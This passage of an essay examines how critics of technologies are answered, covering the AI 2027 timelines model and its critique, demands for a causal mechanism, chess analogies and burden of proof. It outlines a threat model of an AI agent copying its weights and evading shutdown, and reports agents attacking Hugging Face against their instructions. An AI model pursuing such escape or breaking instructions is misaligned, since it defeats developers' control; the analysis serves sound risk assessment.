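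Nader's wider claim was that manufacturers across the industry put styling and cost ahead of safety. He stressed what engineers called the second collision, in which the occupants hit the inside of the car after the car has hit something else. A rigid steering column could crush a driver's chest in a crash he might otherwise have survived. Nader drew this argument from years of crash research by doctors and engineers, and it would have been just as strong if General Motors had never built the Corvair. A finding that the Corvair was about as safe as other cars doesn't rebut his claim that cars in general were less safe than they should have been.

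In September 1966 Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. That year about 5.5 Americans died on the roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, and by the early 2020s the rate was below 1.5. The fall doesn't prove Nader right, since the rate had been falling for decades before he wrote, and better roads, better medical care and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove less carefully and so cancelled out the benefit. A later, more direct estimate weakens the sceptics' case. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the safety agency, calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. He credited over half of these to seat belts and about 80,000 to steering columns designed to absorb the force of a crash.

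The wider claim therefore didn't depend on the Corvair charge, although the charge did much to sell the book. Readers who had relied on Nader's judgement of how cars handle had some reason to trust it less after 1972. They didn't need his judgement on steering columns, because engineers could crash cars and measure the results.

### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In the third case, the people who made the technical errors were warning about AI, and some had worked on it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They published several research supplements with it, including a computer model to estimate when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that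 can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

The critic who took this model apart was a physicist who writes under the name titotal and described himself as "certainly no expert" on AI. His training was still relevant, because he builds computer models for a living and this one had only about 300 lines of code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrated on the part that extends a trend measured by METR. METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, counting the time that a skilled person would need. The forecasters started from tasks of 15 minutes, which the best public system could complete 80% of the time, and assumed that this length would at first double in 4.5 months. In the version of the model that titotal criticised most, each further doubling took 10% less time than the one before.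 Adding up all the doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The task length becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of the starting length, which doesn't appear in the formula. When a Reddit reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, it still gave even odds of a superhuman coder by 2035. titotal also drew a different curve that fitted METR's past measurements just as well. By 2030, his version of the accelerating curve reached infinity, while the other curve predicted tasks a few months long.

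He found a further fault by running the model backwards. The model accounted for AI tools speeding up AI research, but it put the pace of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI. One of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made progress 3–30% faster. titotal also objected to a graph that Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had shared as evidence for their forecast, because the model hadn't produced it.

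The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that the speed of 0.6 came from a bug and that they should have used a real run of the model for the graph, and they paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug alone delayed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After they made all the changes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of their own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

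The model no longer supports the conclusion that superhuman coders will probably arrive by the end of 2027, but on the forecasters' own figures it still supports treating this as a serious possibility. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who might go if the chance that advanced AI arrives before she graduates is only 10%. A person who would change her plans at 50% should now act differently, but someone who would change them at 20% has no new reason to.

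However, titotal would not accept the recalculated 30% as a sound estimate, because it still gives considerable weight to the accelerating curve, which he thinks has almost no support. The forecasters now say they should have given that curve more weight than the original 45%. They argue that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on this measure, so if such a system is possible, growth must eventually outpace any steady rate of doubling. They answer the nanosecond objection by saying that a lower starting point should go with a slower initial doubling. These arguments are better than the ones they first published. But "eventually" needn't mean before 2030, and Lifland found the curve too aggressive for short tasks when he used his own programming experience to estimate where the acceleration would begin. Another reader of the code had put the chance of accelerating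 growth at about zero in *The practical value of flawed models*, but still thought such models had practical uses.

The forecasters had other reasons for taking 2027 seriously, including that many researchers at AI companies did. The team initially based its story's date on Kokotajlo's own estimate, which rested partly on a cruder version of the model, so correcting the published code doesn't remove all his reasons for it. Readers who thought the date came from that code were mistaken.

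The claim that superhuman AI could escape control and kill people doesn't depend on this model. titotal examined only the timelines, and his findings don't directly support or weaken that claim. If the story's events are possible, they are possible in 2035 as well as in 2027, though a later date would give people longer to prepare.

His findings are a reason to trust the other supplements less. He found several bugs in 300 lines of code that the team had published and publicised, which is a reason to expect more in the parts that nobody has checked as closely. But the team did publish its code and offer to pay people for finding mistakes, and forecasters who hide their work will seem more reliable than they are because their mistakes are harder to find. titotal made a mistake too. He called one omission from the team's report a "clear-cut falsehood", then found the missing figure in a table,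 withdrew the charge and apologised. His other criticisms don't depend on that table, so this mistake doesn't weaken them.

### When repairing an argument becomes evasion

If critics may repair their arguments, it can seem that no error counts against them. Papert raised this problem with Dreyfus. If Dreyfus said that Greenblatt's program wasn't a significant development because it played only good tournament chess, then his "near" boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded. If he admitted he had been wrong about chess but said his theory still held, he would have to explain why anyone should trust the same method on translation.

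Papert's second point is more useful. A critic may admit a mistake and keep her conclusion, but the admission ought to lower her confidence in it. The chemical plant's critic can fairly say, "I was wrong about the wind, and I now put the risk at 2%." She is evading the correction if she keeps saying 6%, or says 2% to the engineers and 6% to the newspapers. She can raise her estimate again if she produces the evidence about the river. If she says only that there must be some other way for the plant to kill people, she has replaced a mistaken argument with one that nobody can check.

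A critic's responses to a series of corrections reveal more about how she reached her conclusion than her response to a single one. Suppose she accepts five corrections, each of which lowers the risk by her own reasoning, and after each one she finds a new argument that brings her estimate back to exactly 6%. It is much more likely that she started with 6% and looked for arguments to fit it than that the arguments led back to it by chance. Listeners should then give her figure no more weight than her unsupported opinion.

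By this standard the *AI 2027* forecasters did fairly well. They published the change in their results, which moved a long way toward their critics' position, and added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement. Their new argument for accelerating growth would move the results back the other way, so it deserves the closest scrutiny. Nader had made his wider claim about the industry in the same book as his charge against the Corvair, so he didn't need to retreat to it. Readers would have had more reason for suspicion if he had introduced it only after the government's tests.

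Dreyfus's defenders could fairly point out that his sentence about amateur chess described the programs of 1965, but they could not fairly use it to protect a prediction he had made elsewhere in the paper. Years later, he and his brother contrasted two visions of what computers could be, one of making a mind and the other of modeling the brain (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). A defender can now reasonably narrow Dreyfus's claim to the first approach and say he was right about it, provided the defender also says that the original claim covered every digital computer and was false.

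Builders revise their forecasts too. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and it took 30 years longer. The missed deadline was no reason to conclude that it would never happen, but anyone who had planned around his date was entitled to an admission that it was wrong and a reason to believe the next forecast.

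## The demand for a concrete mechanism

The chemical plant's critic was evading a correction when she said there must be some other way for the plant to kill people. Builders make a similar complaint about warnings that never explained how the harm would happen. They ask for a mechanism, the sequence of causes that would lead to the harm, and they may treat a critic who can't supply one as someone who doesn't understand the technology.

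People who ask for a mechanism may want a full causal story, a plausible route to the outcome, or a testable prediction. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge is going to fail. For a full causal story, she would have to explain which bolt will crack, under what load, and how the crack will bring down the deck. For a plausible route, she could explain that road salt is corroding the bolts that hold up the deck. For a testable prediction, she could say that the deck will sag another two centimetres before spring, without explaining why. She may be able to give the last two but not the full story, because nobody knows which bolt will fail first. It would still be foolish to keep driving over the bridge while waiting for the full story.

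### Alfred Wegener and continental drift

Early in the twentieth century, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar fossils and rocks turn up on continents that oceans now separate. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left traces across almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* explains that these traces clustered around the South Pole on Wegener's map of the ancient continents.

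Wegener didn't know what had moved the continents. He tentatively suggested a centrifugal force from the Earth's rotation, and waves in the Earth caused by the pull of the sun and moon. According to CUNY's *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues*, scientists at the time calculated that both forces were too weak. Wegener acknowledged the problem, writing in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". His one geophysical proof, an apparent change in Greenland's longitude, came from measurement errors, as *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2013) points out.

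Dewey (2015), in *A harbinger of plate tectonics*, reports that the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys went further and called continental drift impossible because no known mechanism could explain it. Jeffreys assumed that weak continents would have to plough through a stronger ocean floor. He was right that they couldn't, but continents sit in plates 80–100 kilometres thick, which carry them along at a few centimetres a year. Jeffreys had good reason to reject one mechanism and treated this as proof that there was none, which is the mistake Papert accused Dreyfus of making about computer programs.

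The British geologist Arthur Holmes offered a better mechanism during the dispute. He proposed that heat from radioactive elements drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust. The currents rise under mid-ocean ridges, sink at deep trenches, and drag the continents between them. Some geophysicists objected that earthquake waves show that the Earth is solid. Holmes answered that rock can be rigid during an earthquake and still flow under a force that lasts for millions of years. The flow can be very slow, since an ocean widening by 3 centimetres a year reaches a width of 4,800 kilometres in 160 million years, roughly the age of the Atlantic.

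Geologists now broadly accept Holmes's account, but it persuaded few Americans at the time. The historian Oreskes argues, in *Continental Drift* and at book length in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), that American geologists objected to drift because it offended their standards of good practice. Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards, and drift conflicted with a model of how mountains float on denser rock that had served American surveyors well. In *Continental Drift*, she says the usual explanation, that scientists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, is false. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause. As an alternative to drift, two geologists proposed in 1933 that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. This idea won wide acceptance, although the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils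 they were supposed to explain.

Dewey gives Jeffreys's objection more weight than Oreskes does, and both may be partly right. Jeffreys was influential and did argue from the lack of a mechanism, but people who ask for a mechanism, get a reasonable one and remain just as hostile probably had another objection all along.

A testable prediction did much more to change geologists' minds. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and rock records the field's direction as it forms. If new sea floor forms at the ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. By 1966, scientists had confirmed the stripes using measurements that the US Navy had paid for. In 1965, Bullard, Everett and Smith had used a computer to fit together the continents around the Atlantic. Dewey stresses that they treated whether the continents had moved and what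 had moved them as separate questions.

### Smoking and lung cancer

In January 1965 the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, on when doctors may conclude that one thing causes another. His main example was smoking, which he had thought about for more than fifteen years. Among doctors who didn't smoke, 0.07 in every 1,000 died of lung cancer each year. The rate was 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more, which is about 32 times the rate for non-smokers.

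Sceptics suggested that some hidden trait might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, a reprint of a review from 1959, argued that the excess was too large for that. Suppose smoking does nothing and the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by *r*. If a share *p* of smokers and a smaller share *q* of non-smokers have the trait, the smokers' death rate divided by the non-smokers' is

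(1 + *p*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*r* − 1)),

which is never more than *p*/*q*, however large *r* is. To explain a ninefold difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, so would at least 90% of smokers, and Hill thought researchers should easily detect anything so closely tied to smoking. If nobody could, he felt entitled to reject "the vague contention of the armchair critic" that such a feature might still exist.

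Hill said it would help if the suspected cause were biologically plausible, but added that "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand". What seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on vermin, although lice do carry the disease.

In another of Hill's cases, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death would have been expected at ordinary rates. Eleven more died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the expected number was a fraction of one. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, and nobody who started work after that year developed cancer of the nose. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that any of his colleagues would hesitate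 to call the refinery a grave hazard.

The case against smoking did have part of a mechanism by then. Hill cited changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and substances in cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. In 1996 researchers showed how one of these substances, benzo[a]pyrene, damages a gene called p53, which helps prevent uncontrolled cell division. *The p53 tumour suppressor gene and the tobacco industry* (2005) reports that this gene is mutated in 60% of lung cancers. The paper came from UCSF, and the university (UCSF, 2005) describes how tobacco companies kept supporting research that challenged the link even after the 1996 finding.

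A company can always point to another gap in the explanation. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that every mechanism needs a further mechanism beneath it. Lowering blood pressure prevents some strokes because it makes blood vessels less likely to tear. One can then ask how that works in the cells of the vessel wall, then in their molecules, and so on down to laws of physics that nobody can explain further. A doctor can prescribe the right pills without answering any of these questions. A demand for a full causal explanation therefore has no natural end unless the person making it says in advance how much detail would be enough.

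### When a missing mechanism should count

People remember Wegener because he was right. Samuel Warren Carey, a geologist who did important work on moving continents, also believed that the Earth had expanded. That theory never had a convincing mechanism, and magnetic evidence from ancient rocks showed that the planet had stayed the same size. It was reasonable for geologists to doubt Carey partly because nobody could explain what would make the Earth expand.

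Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose a certain kind of study finds a link 80% of the time when the link is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. One such study reports that living beside a busy road causes strokes. Air pollution and noise are plausible causes, so a reader might have put the chance of a link at 30% beforehand, and should now put it at about 87%. Another study, equally well run, reports that living at an even-numbered address causes strokes. A reader who gave this one chance in 1,000 should now put it at

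(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016,

or less than 2%. The evidence from the two studies is the same, but the claim about house numbers began so far behind that it is still probably false.

Hill himself drew more cautious conclusions because of evidence about mechanisms. He ran the first randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, and it went well. But according to *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, he did not accept that the trial had established the drug's effectiveness, because bacteria were known to become resistant to it.

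A missing mechanism counts more against a claim when people would expect to know of one if the claim were true. In 1854 John Snow found that cholera killed people in 71 of every 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water by one London company, against 5 in every 10,000 supplied by a rival with cleaner water. He couldn't say what in the water was killing them, but medicine had no accepted theory of germs, so he wouldn't have known the mechanism whether or not he was right. A missing mechanism would count more against a claim that house numbers cause strokes, because people understand house numbers far better than Victorian doctors understood disease, and somebody should be able to suggest how the numbers could do it.

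Researchers understand so little of what happens inside large AI models that their failure to explain how a harmful goal might form is weak evidence that none will. But specialists know much more about viruses, power grids and factories. If they searched hard for a way that software could use these to kill everyone and found that every route failed, that would be a substantial reason to doubt that AI could do it.

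AI also differs from these historical cases in a way that favours the builders. Hill had death certificates, and Wegener had fossils and the marks of ancient ice. They could do without a mechanism because they were explaining something that had already happened. Nobody has observed an AI system causing human extinction, so a critic who predicts it has no comparable evidence and has to rely largely on a plausible account of how it could happen.

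### What people ask of AI's critics

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known demand of this kind in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked those who fear that AI will kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know when a danger zone was getting close, and complained that almost the only answer he got was that nobody can prove it won't happen. His venture capital firm invests in AI companies, but the questions are reasonable whoever asks them. If there really is no other answer, he is right to be unimpressed, just as Hill was when defenders of smoking told him he couldn't rule out a hidden cause.

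Andreessen can reasonably ask for tests of the steps that lead to the final outcome, but not of the outcome itself, since nobody would be left to record a positive result. Critics might predict that capable agents will break their instructions when they can't succeed by following them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so. If large numbers of agents had repeatedly followed their instructions in that situation, the critics would have had to lower their estimates of the risk. Andreessen also says that people control AI "like any other technology", so he should be able to say what would show him that they had stopped controlling it.

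Tim van Erven was asking for a plausible route when he complained that the AI Impacts survey didn't specify "by which mechanism" AI would cause extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the same survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he wanted funding instead for research that would carefully assess each risk and benefit.

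In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) demands a mechanism for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one still. He grants that existing programs can improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own language model. But he thinks people who predict an "intelligence explosion" have to explain how such a process could produce new concepts, as physicists did when they moved from Newton's mechanics to relativity, and keep producing them ever faster. He compares these people to biologists who have made many components of a living cell but, after seventy years, still can't assemble a cell from simple chemicals.

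Klainerman's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a collection of improved parts will start to improve itself indefinitely. It also creates a problem for his argument, because life did arise from simple chemicals at least once, and our inability to explain how does not make that doubtful. He could answer that he is discussing what engineers can build on purpose, but engineers built today's language models without being able to explain what goes on inside them.

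Klainerman's demand for a concrete mechanism is fair when someone claims that an intelligence explosion will happen. It has less bearing on warnings that don't depend on one. An AI system could break into a hospital's computers with methods people already know, without discovering anything comparable to relativity. Klainerman himself says that failures of control matter even when nobody intends harm.

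### Losing to a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their 2025 book that a person can expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without foreseeing the moves. Someone who could predict every move would be as good as the opponent. They think the demand to know exactly how a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity is impossible to meet for the same reason.

They are right about chess, and the standard rating system shows how precise such a forecast can be. A player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher can expect to score, on average,

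1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The MIT program that beat Dreyfus had a rating of about 1400. Against a player rated 2800, around the level of the best humans, it could expect to score one point in roughly 3,000 games. Nothing in this calculation mentions a move.

But the calculation does need the ratings, which come from the results of many earlier games played under the same rules, and humanity has no such record against a superintelligence. The forecast also assumes, without showing, that the stronger player exists and is trying to win. People who doubt the danger of AI often doubt one or both of these things.

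Skill also matters less in some contests than in others. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent club player. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies, and a machine inventing a new weapon would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Ball relied on advantages like these when he argued that people would notice an AI system gathering the tools it needed.

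A defender of the analogy can point to contests outside chess. In a reader's comment under the blog post *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, two monkeys in 1777 discuss whether humans are a threat to their forest. One thinks they are and, when asked how, suggests machetes and "boom-sticks". It never imagines dams, motorways or machines that can clear the forest in a year. The monkey is right that humans are a threat, although it is wrong about how. This is a better comparison than chess because the two sides compete in the real world, without agreed rules. But the commenter chose the example knowing what humans went on to do, and a monkey that had warned about every clever animal would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

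The chess reply therefore shows that critics don't need to give a full causal story. They still have to show by other means that AI systems could become far more capable than people, that these systems might act against people, and that their greater intelligence would outweigh what people already control.

### Too vague or too far-fetched

People can dismiss a critic's answer to this demand whether it is general or specific. They call her warning vague if she says only that very capable AI systems might escape control and do terrible harm, but they call it science fiction if she describes a system that orders DNA from a laboratory, tricks a technician into assembling it, and releases a virus that causes no symptoms for three months.

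Both complaints can be accurate, because extra detail makes a story clearer and less probable at the same time. Suppose her story has five steps and she gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

A critic who gives an example of how a technology could cause a catastrophe may be quite confident of each step and should still expect events to go differently. Builders who ask for an example make a mistake if they then treat its low probability as the probability of any catastrophe at all. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and think the example is more likely than the vague warning because they can picture it.

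Robinson, a left-wing writer, dismissed AI risk as science fiction. The blog post about Robinson answers that any prediction about the distant future will sound like science fiction, as ChatGPT would have when the blogger's parents were children. But many inventions that never appeared would have sounded like science fiction too, so how a prediction sounds is poor evidence for or against it.

The critic can escape this dilemma by saying which parts of her story are essential claims and which are only illustrations. If the DNA laboratory is an illustration, refuting it barely weakens her argument. If her argument depends on a system being able to deceive people for months without detection, she should say so before anyone tests that claim. Otherwise she can call any step an illustration as soon as someone refutes it. Builders must also say in advance whether they want a full story, a route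 or a prediction.

### Adding up many routes

A critic may admit that each route to a catastrophe is unlikely and argue that there are many of them. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6%. A builder who examined the ten routes one at a time could truthfully say every time that this one probably won't happen, and would be wrong to conclude that the total was also about 1%.

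Independence is a strong assumption, though. Most routes to a loss of control require the same thing to happen first, such as the appearance of a system that is able and inclined to escape its developers. Suppose this shared condition has a 10% chance, and that each route then has a 10% chance of its own. Taken separately, each route still comes to 1%, but the total is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.065,

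or about 6.5%. However many routes the critic adds, it can't rise above 10%.

If a builder refutes one of the ten routes, the total falls only from 6.5% to 6.1%. Refuting five lowers it to 4.1%. Showing that the shared condition has a 5% chance rather than 10% lowers it to 3.3%, even with all ten routes still open. Builders who want to reassure people should therefore spend less time ridiculing particular scenarios and more time addressing whether such a system is likely to appear.

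A critic can inflate the total probability by padding the list of routes. A hundred independent routes at 1% each would give a total of 63%, and a critic could reach a hundred by counting each species of virus separately. But splitting one route into ten should also split its probability. The 1% may be too high as well, since people often write it when they mean "very unlikely". If the right figure for each of the original ten routes were 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 10,000. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* remarks that in medical research it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost anything after the fact. Inventing a plausible disaster is nearly as easy. However, no list is complete, and the total should also include routes that nobody has thought of.

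### When the demand is fair

To prevent a harm, a government needs to know only as much about how it would happen as the defence requires. It does need to know something, since checks on orders for synthetic DNA would not stop an attack on a power grid. London officials disabled the pump on Broad Street because Snow had linked it to cholera, and they didn't have to know about the bacterium, which Robert Koch isolated some thirty years later. In Vienna, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far more women died of infection after childbirth in the ward run by medical students, who came there after dissecting corpses. He greatly reduced the deaths by making the students disinfect their hands. Leading obstetricians rejected his findings, and Buis and van Roosmalen say it took about fifty years and many deaths to convince most of them.

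It is also fair to ask for a mechanism when comparing risks. An official with money for one project can't choose sensibly between AI, pandemics and earthquakes if no one has described what would happen in one of the three cases. A critic who specifies a mechanism also makes her claim refutable, because other people can look for a step that fails. Which side has to supply the evidence, and how much, is a separate question about the burden of proof.

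Computer security specialists have a practical way of meeting the demand, called a threat model. It names who or what might cause a harm, the steps they would have to take, and the defence that could stop each step. Suppose a critic fears that an AI agent will copy its own weights to outside computers and keep running there after its developer shuts it down. She could write the fear out like this:

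| Step | What would test it | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can break into the store that holds its weights | Let it try on a realistic copy of the store | Tighter access and better security |
| It tries to do so without instructions | Give it tasks where escaping would help, and watch | Changes to its training |
| It moves a very large file without anyone noticing | Have staff look for a practice transfer | Limits on outgoing data |
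| It finds computers to run on and stays there | Check how easily it can rent or steal them | Identity checks by companies that rent out computers |

The table gives Andreessen most of what he asked for. Each row contains a falsifiable hypothesis, and the developer gets closer to a danger zone as its agents pass more of the tests. If agents consistently fail at one step, even though the testers have tried hard to help them succeed, the critic should lower her estimate for this route. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the first two rows because the agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack, but it doesn't show that they would try to copy themselves.

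A threat model covers only the routes its authors have thought of, so it can't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about moves that nobody foresees. General precautions, such as limits on what an agent can reach and a reliable way to shut it down, also help against some unforeseen moves. Responsible critics also shouldn't publish every detail. A biologist who has worked out how a model could help someone make a deadly virus would reveal the method if she met the demand in full. She can show it in confidence to the developer or to government testers, and publish only the kind of help the model gave and how she tested it. Readers will then have to take part of her warning on trust.

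## Who has to prove what, and to what standard

A biologist who keeps a dangerous method secret can't prove to the public that her warning is right. Whether the public may then ignore her depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither proves its case. In a criminal trial the prosecution has this burden, so a jury that is unsure of guilt has to acquit.

People often confuse this rule with the duty to produce evidence and the standard of proof. The duty to produce evidence can pass back and forth between the two sides. If the police find a man's fingerprints inside a safe, he would be wise to explain them, but the prosecution still has to prove theft. The standard of proof is how strong a case has to be. Civil courts in Britain and America usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

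American law has put the burden of proof on different parties for medicines and industrial chemicals. In 1937 a liquid medicine for throat infections killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that an industrial chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before it could restrict it. If studies of a substance were inconclusive, a new drug was kept off the market while an industrial chemical could still be sold, whether or not the substance was actually harmful.

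The burden of proof affects the lack-of-standing reply. A builder who has shown that a critic knows nothing about the technology still needs evidence before he can call the risk negligible. But if the critic has the burden of proof, the builder can go ahead without that evidence, because the critic has lost by default. The builder is then relying on a rule about who must prove what, and he should be able to defend that rule.

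### How the burden moves

Suppose a landlord installs a new kind of lift, and a tenant asks whether it is safe. He tells her that nobody has been hurt. She mentions a grinding noise. He asks whether she is an engineer and whether she can show that the noise means a fault, and she can't. At first the landlord had to show that the lift was safe, but by the end the tenant had to show that it was dangerous, though neither of them had given a reason for the change.

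The phrase "there is no evidence of danger" makes the change easy to miss because it is true both of a lift that inspectors have taken apart and passed and of one that nobody has inspected.

A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten called this sort of dispute "null hypothesis football". (A null hypothesis is what a researcher assumes until the evidence overturns it.) One side assumes that AI poses no risk until someone proves otherwise, and the other assumes that AI is risky until someone proves it safe. Critics can shift the burden of proof too. Someone who says that all AI research must stop until builders prove that no system will ever escape control has set a standard that no technology could meet, and should justify it.

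There are respectable reasons to put the burden of proof on critics, because most new products don't cause catastrophes, accusations are easy to make, and people shouldn't need permission for everything they do. But there are also reasons to put it on builders. They can usually test a product more cheaply than outsiders can, they collect the profits while other people bear part of the risk, and some harms can't be undone. The last reason is the strongest when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

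### Robert Kehoe and leaded petrol

In the early 1920s researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers making it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died, and dozens more fell ill. The US Surgeon General called a conference the following May. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, which sold the additive, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

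Nobody had yet proved that exhaust fumes were poisoning the public, and Kehoe and Henderson disagreed about what to do in the meantime. A government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might cause harm it hadn't had time to observe, and urged that the research continue. The government did little further research. Instead, Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont paid for Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which for about forty years produced most of what doctors knew about lead. According to the journalist Jamie Kitman's history of leaded petrol, the laboratory's contract gave the sponsors the right to comment on manuscripts before publication.

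Kehoe's research helped make the factories safer. He also concluded that people excrete lead about as fast as they take it in, and that poisoning begins only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, far more than most people had. He took the lead he found in villagers in rural Mexico as a sign that some lead in the body is natural, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

His 1925 promise sounded generous, but in practice it meant that critics had to show harm while the companies selling the product paid for nearly all the research that could have shown it.

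The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out that the Earth is about 4.55 billion years old. That work involved measuring minute traces of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own skin kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans typically carried about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people would without industry.

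Kehoe had reviewed the paper for a journal. He recommended publishing it so that others could refute it, but he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the biology. The next year he told a Senate subcommittee, perhaps correctly, that he had more experience in this field than anyone else alive. He had gained that experience through work his sponsors paid for.

Kehoe had a point, because Patterson wasn't a toxicologist, and finding that people carry a hundred times the natural amount of lead doesn't show that this amount hurts them. But Patterson probably knew more than anyone about how much lead would be present without industry, and Kehoe's reassurance depended on that amount. If typical levels were natural, human bodies could plausibly cope with them. But if they came mostly from petrol, paint and solder, everyone Kehoe had used for comparison was contaminated, and their apparent good health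 was much weaker evidence that those levels were safe.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. A federal appeals court ruled for the agency in 1976, five to four. The law let the agency act against fuels that "will endanger" public health, and the majority said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" on a question at the limits of scientific knowledge.

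Some of the best evidence came after the court's ruling. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that schoolchildren with more lead in their shed milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests, and other researchers argued for years over whether he had allowed for differences between families. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, largely because petrol contained less lead. If the court had accepted Ethyl's standard, most of those children would have gone on breathing leaded exhaust while researchers argued.

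### The night before the Challenger launch

Henderson and Patterson were outsiders, but on 27 January 1986 the burden of proof shifted against people who had helped to build the technology they were worried about. The space shuttle Challenger was due to take off from Florida the next morning in unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints, letting hot gas escape. In a telephone conference that evening, they recommended that NASA wait until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

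NASA managers objected that the data were inconclusive, since gas had also got past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

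In testimony published by the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that they had had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Usually, the contractor had to show before a flight that it was ready. Lund agreed that they had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and added, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

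The data were better than the managers thought. They had compared only the flights on which an O-ring was damaged, and these were spread across the range of temperatures. The Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, three had damaged rings. All four of the colder launches did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

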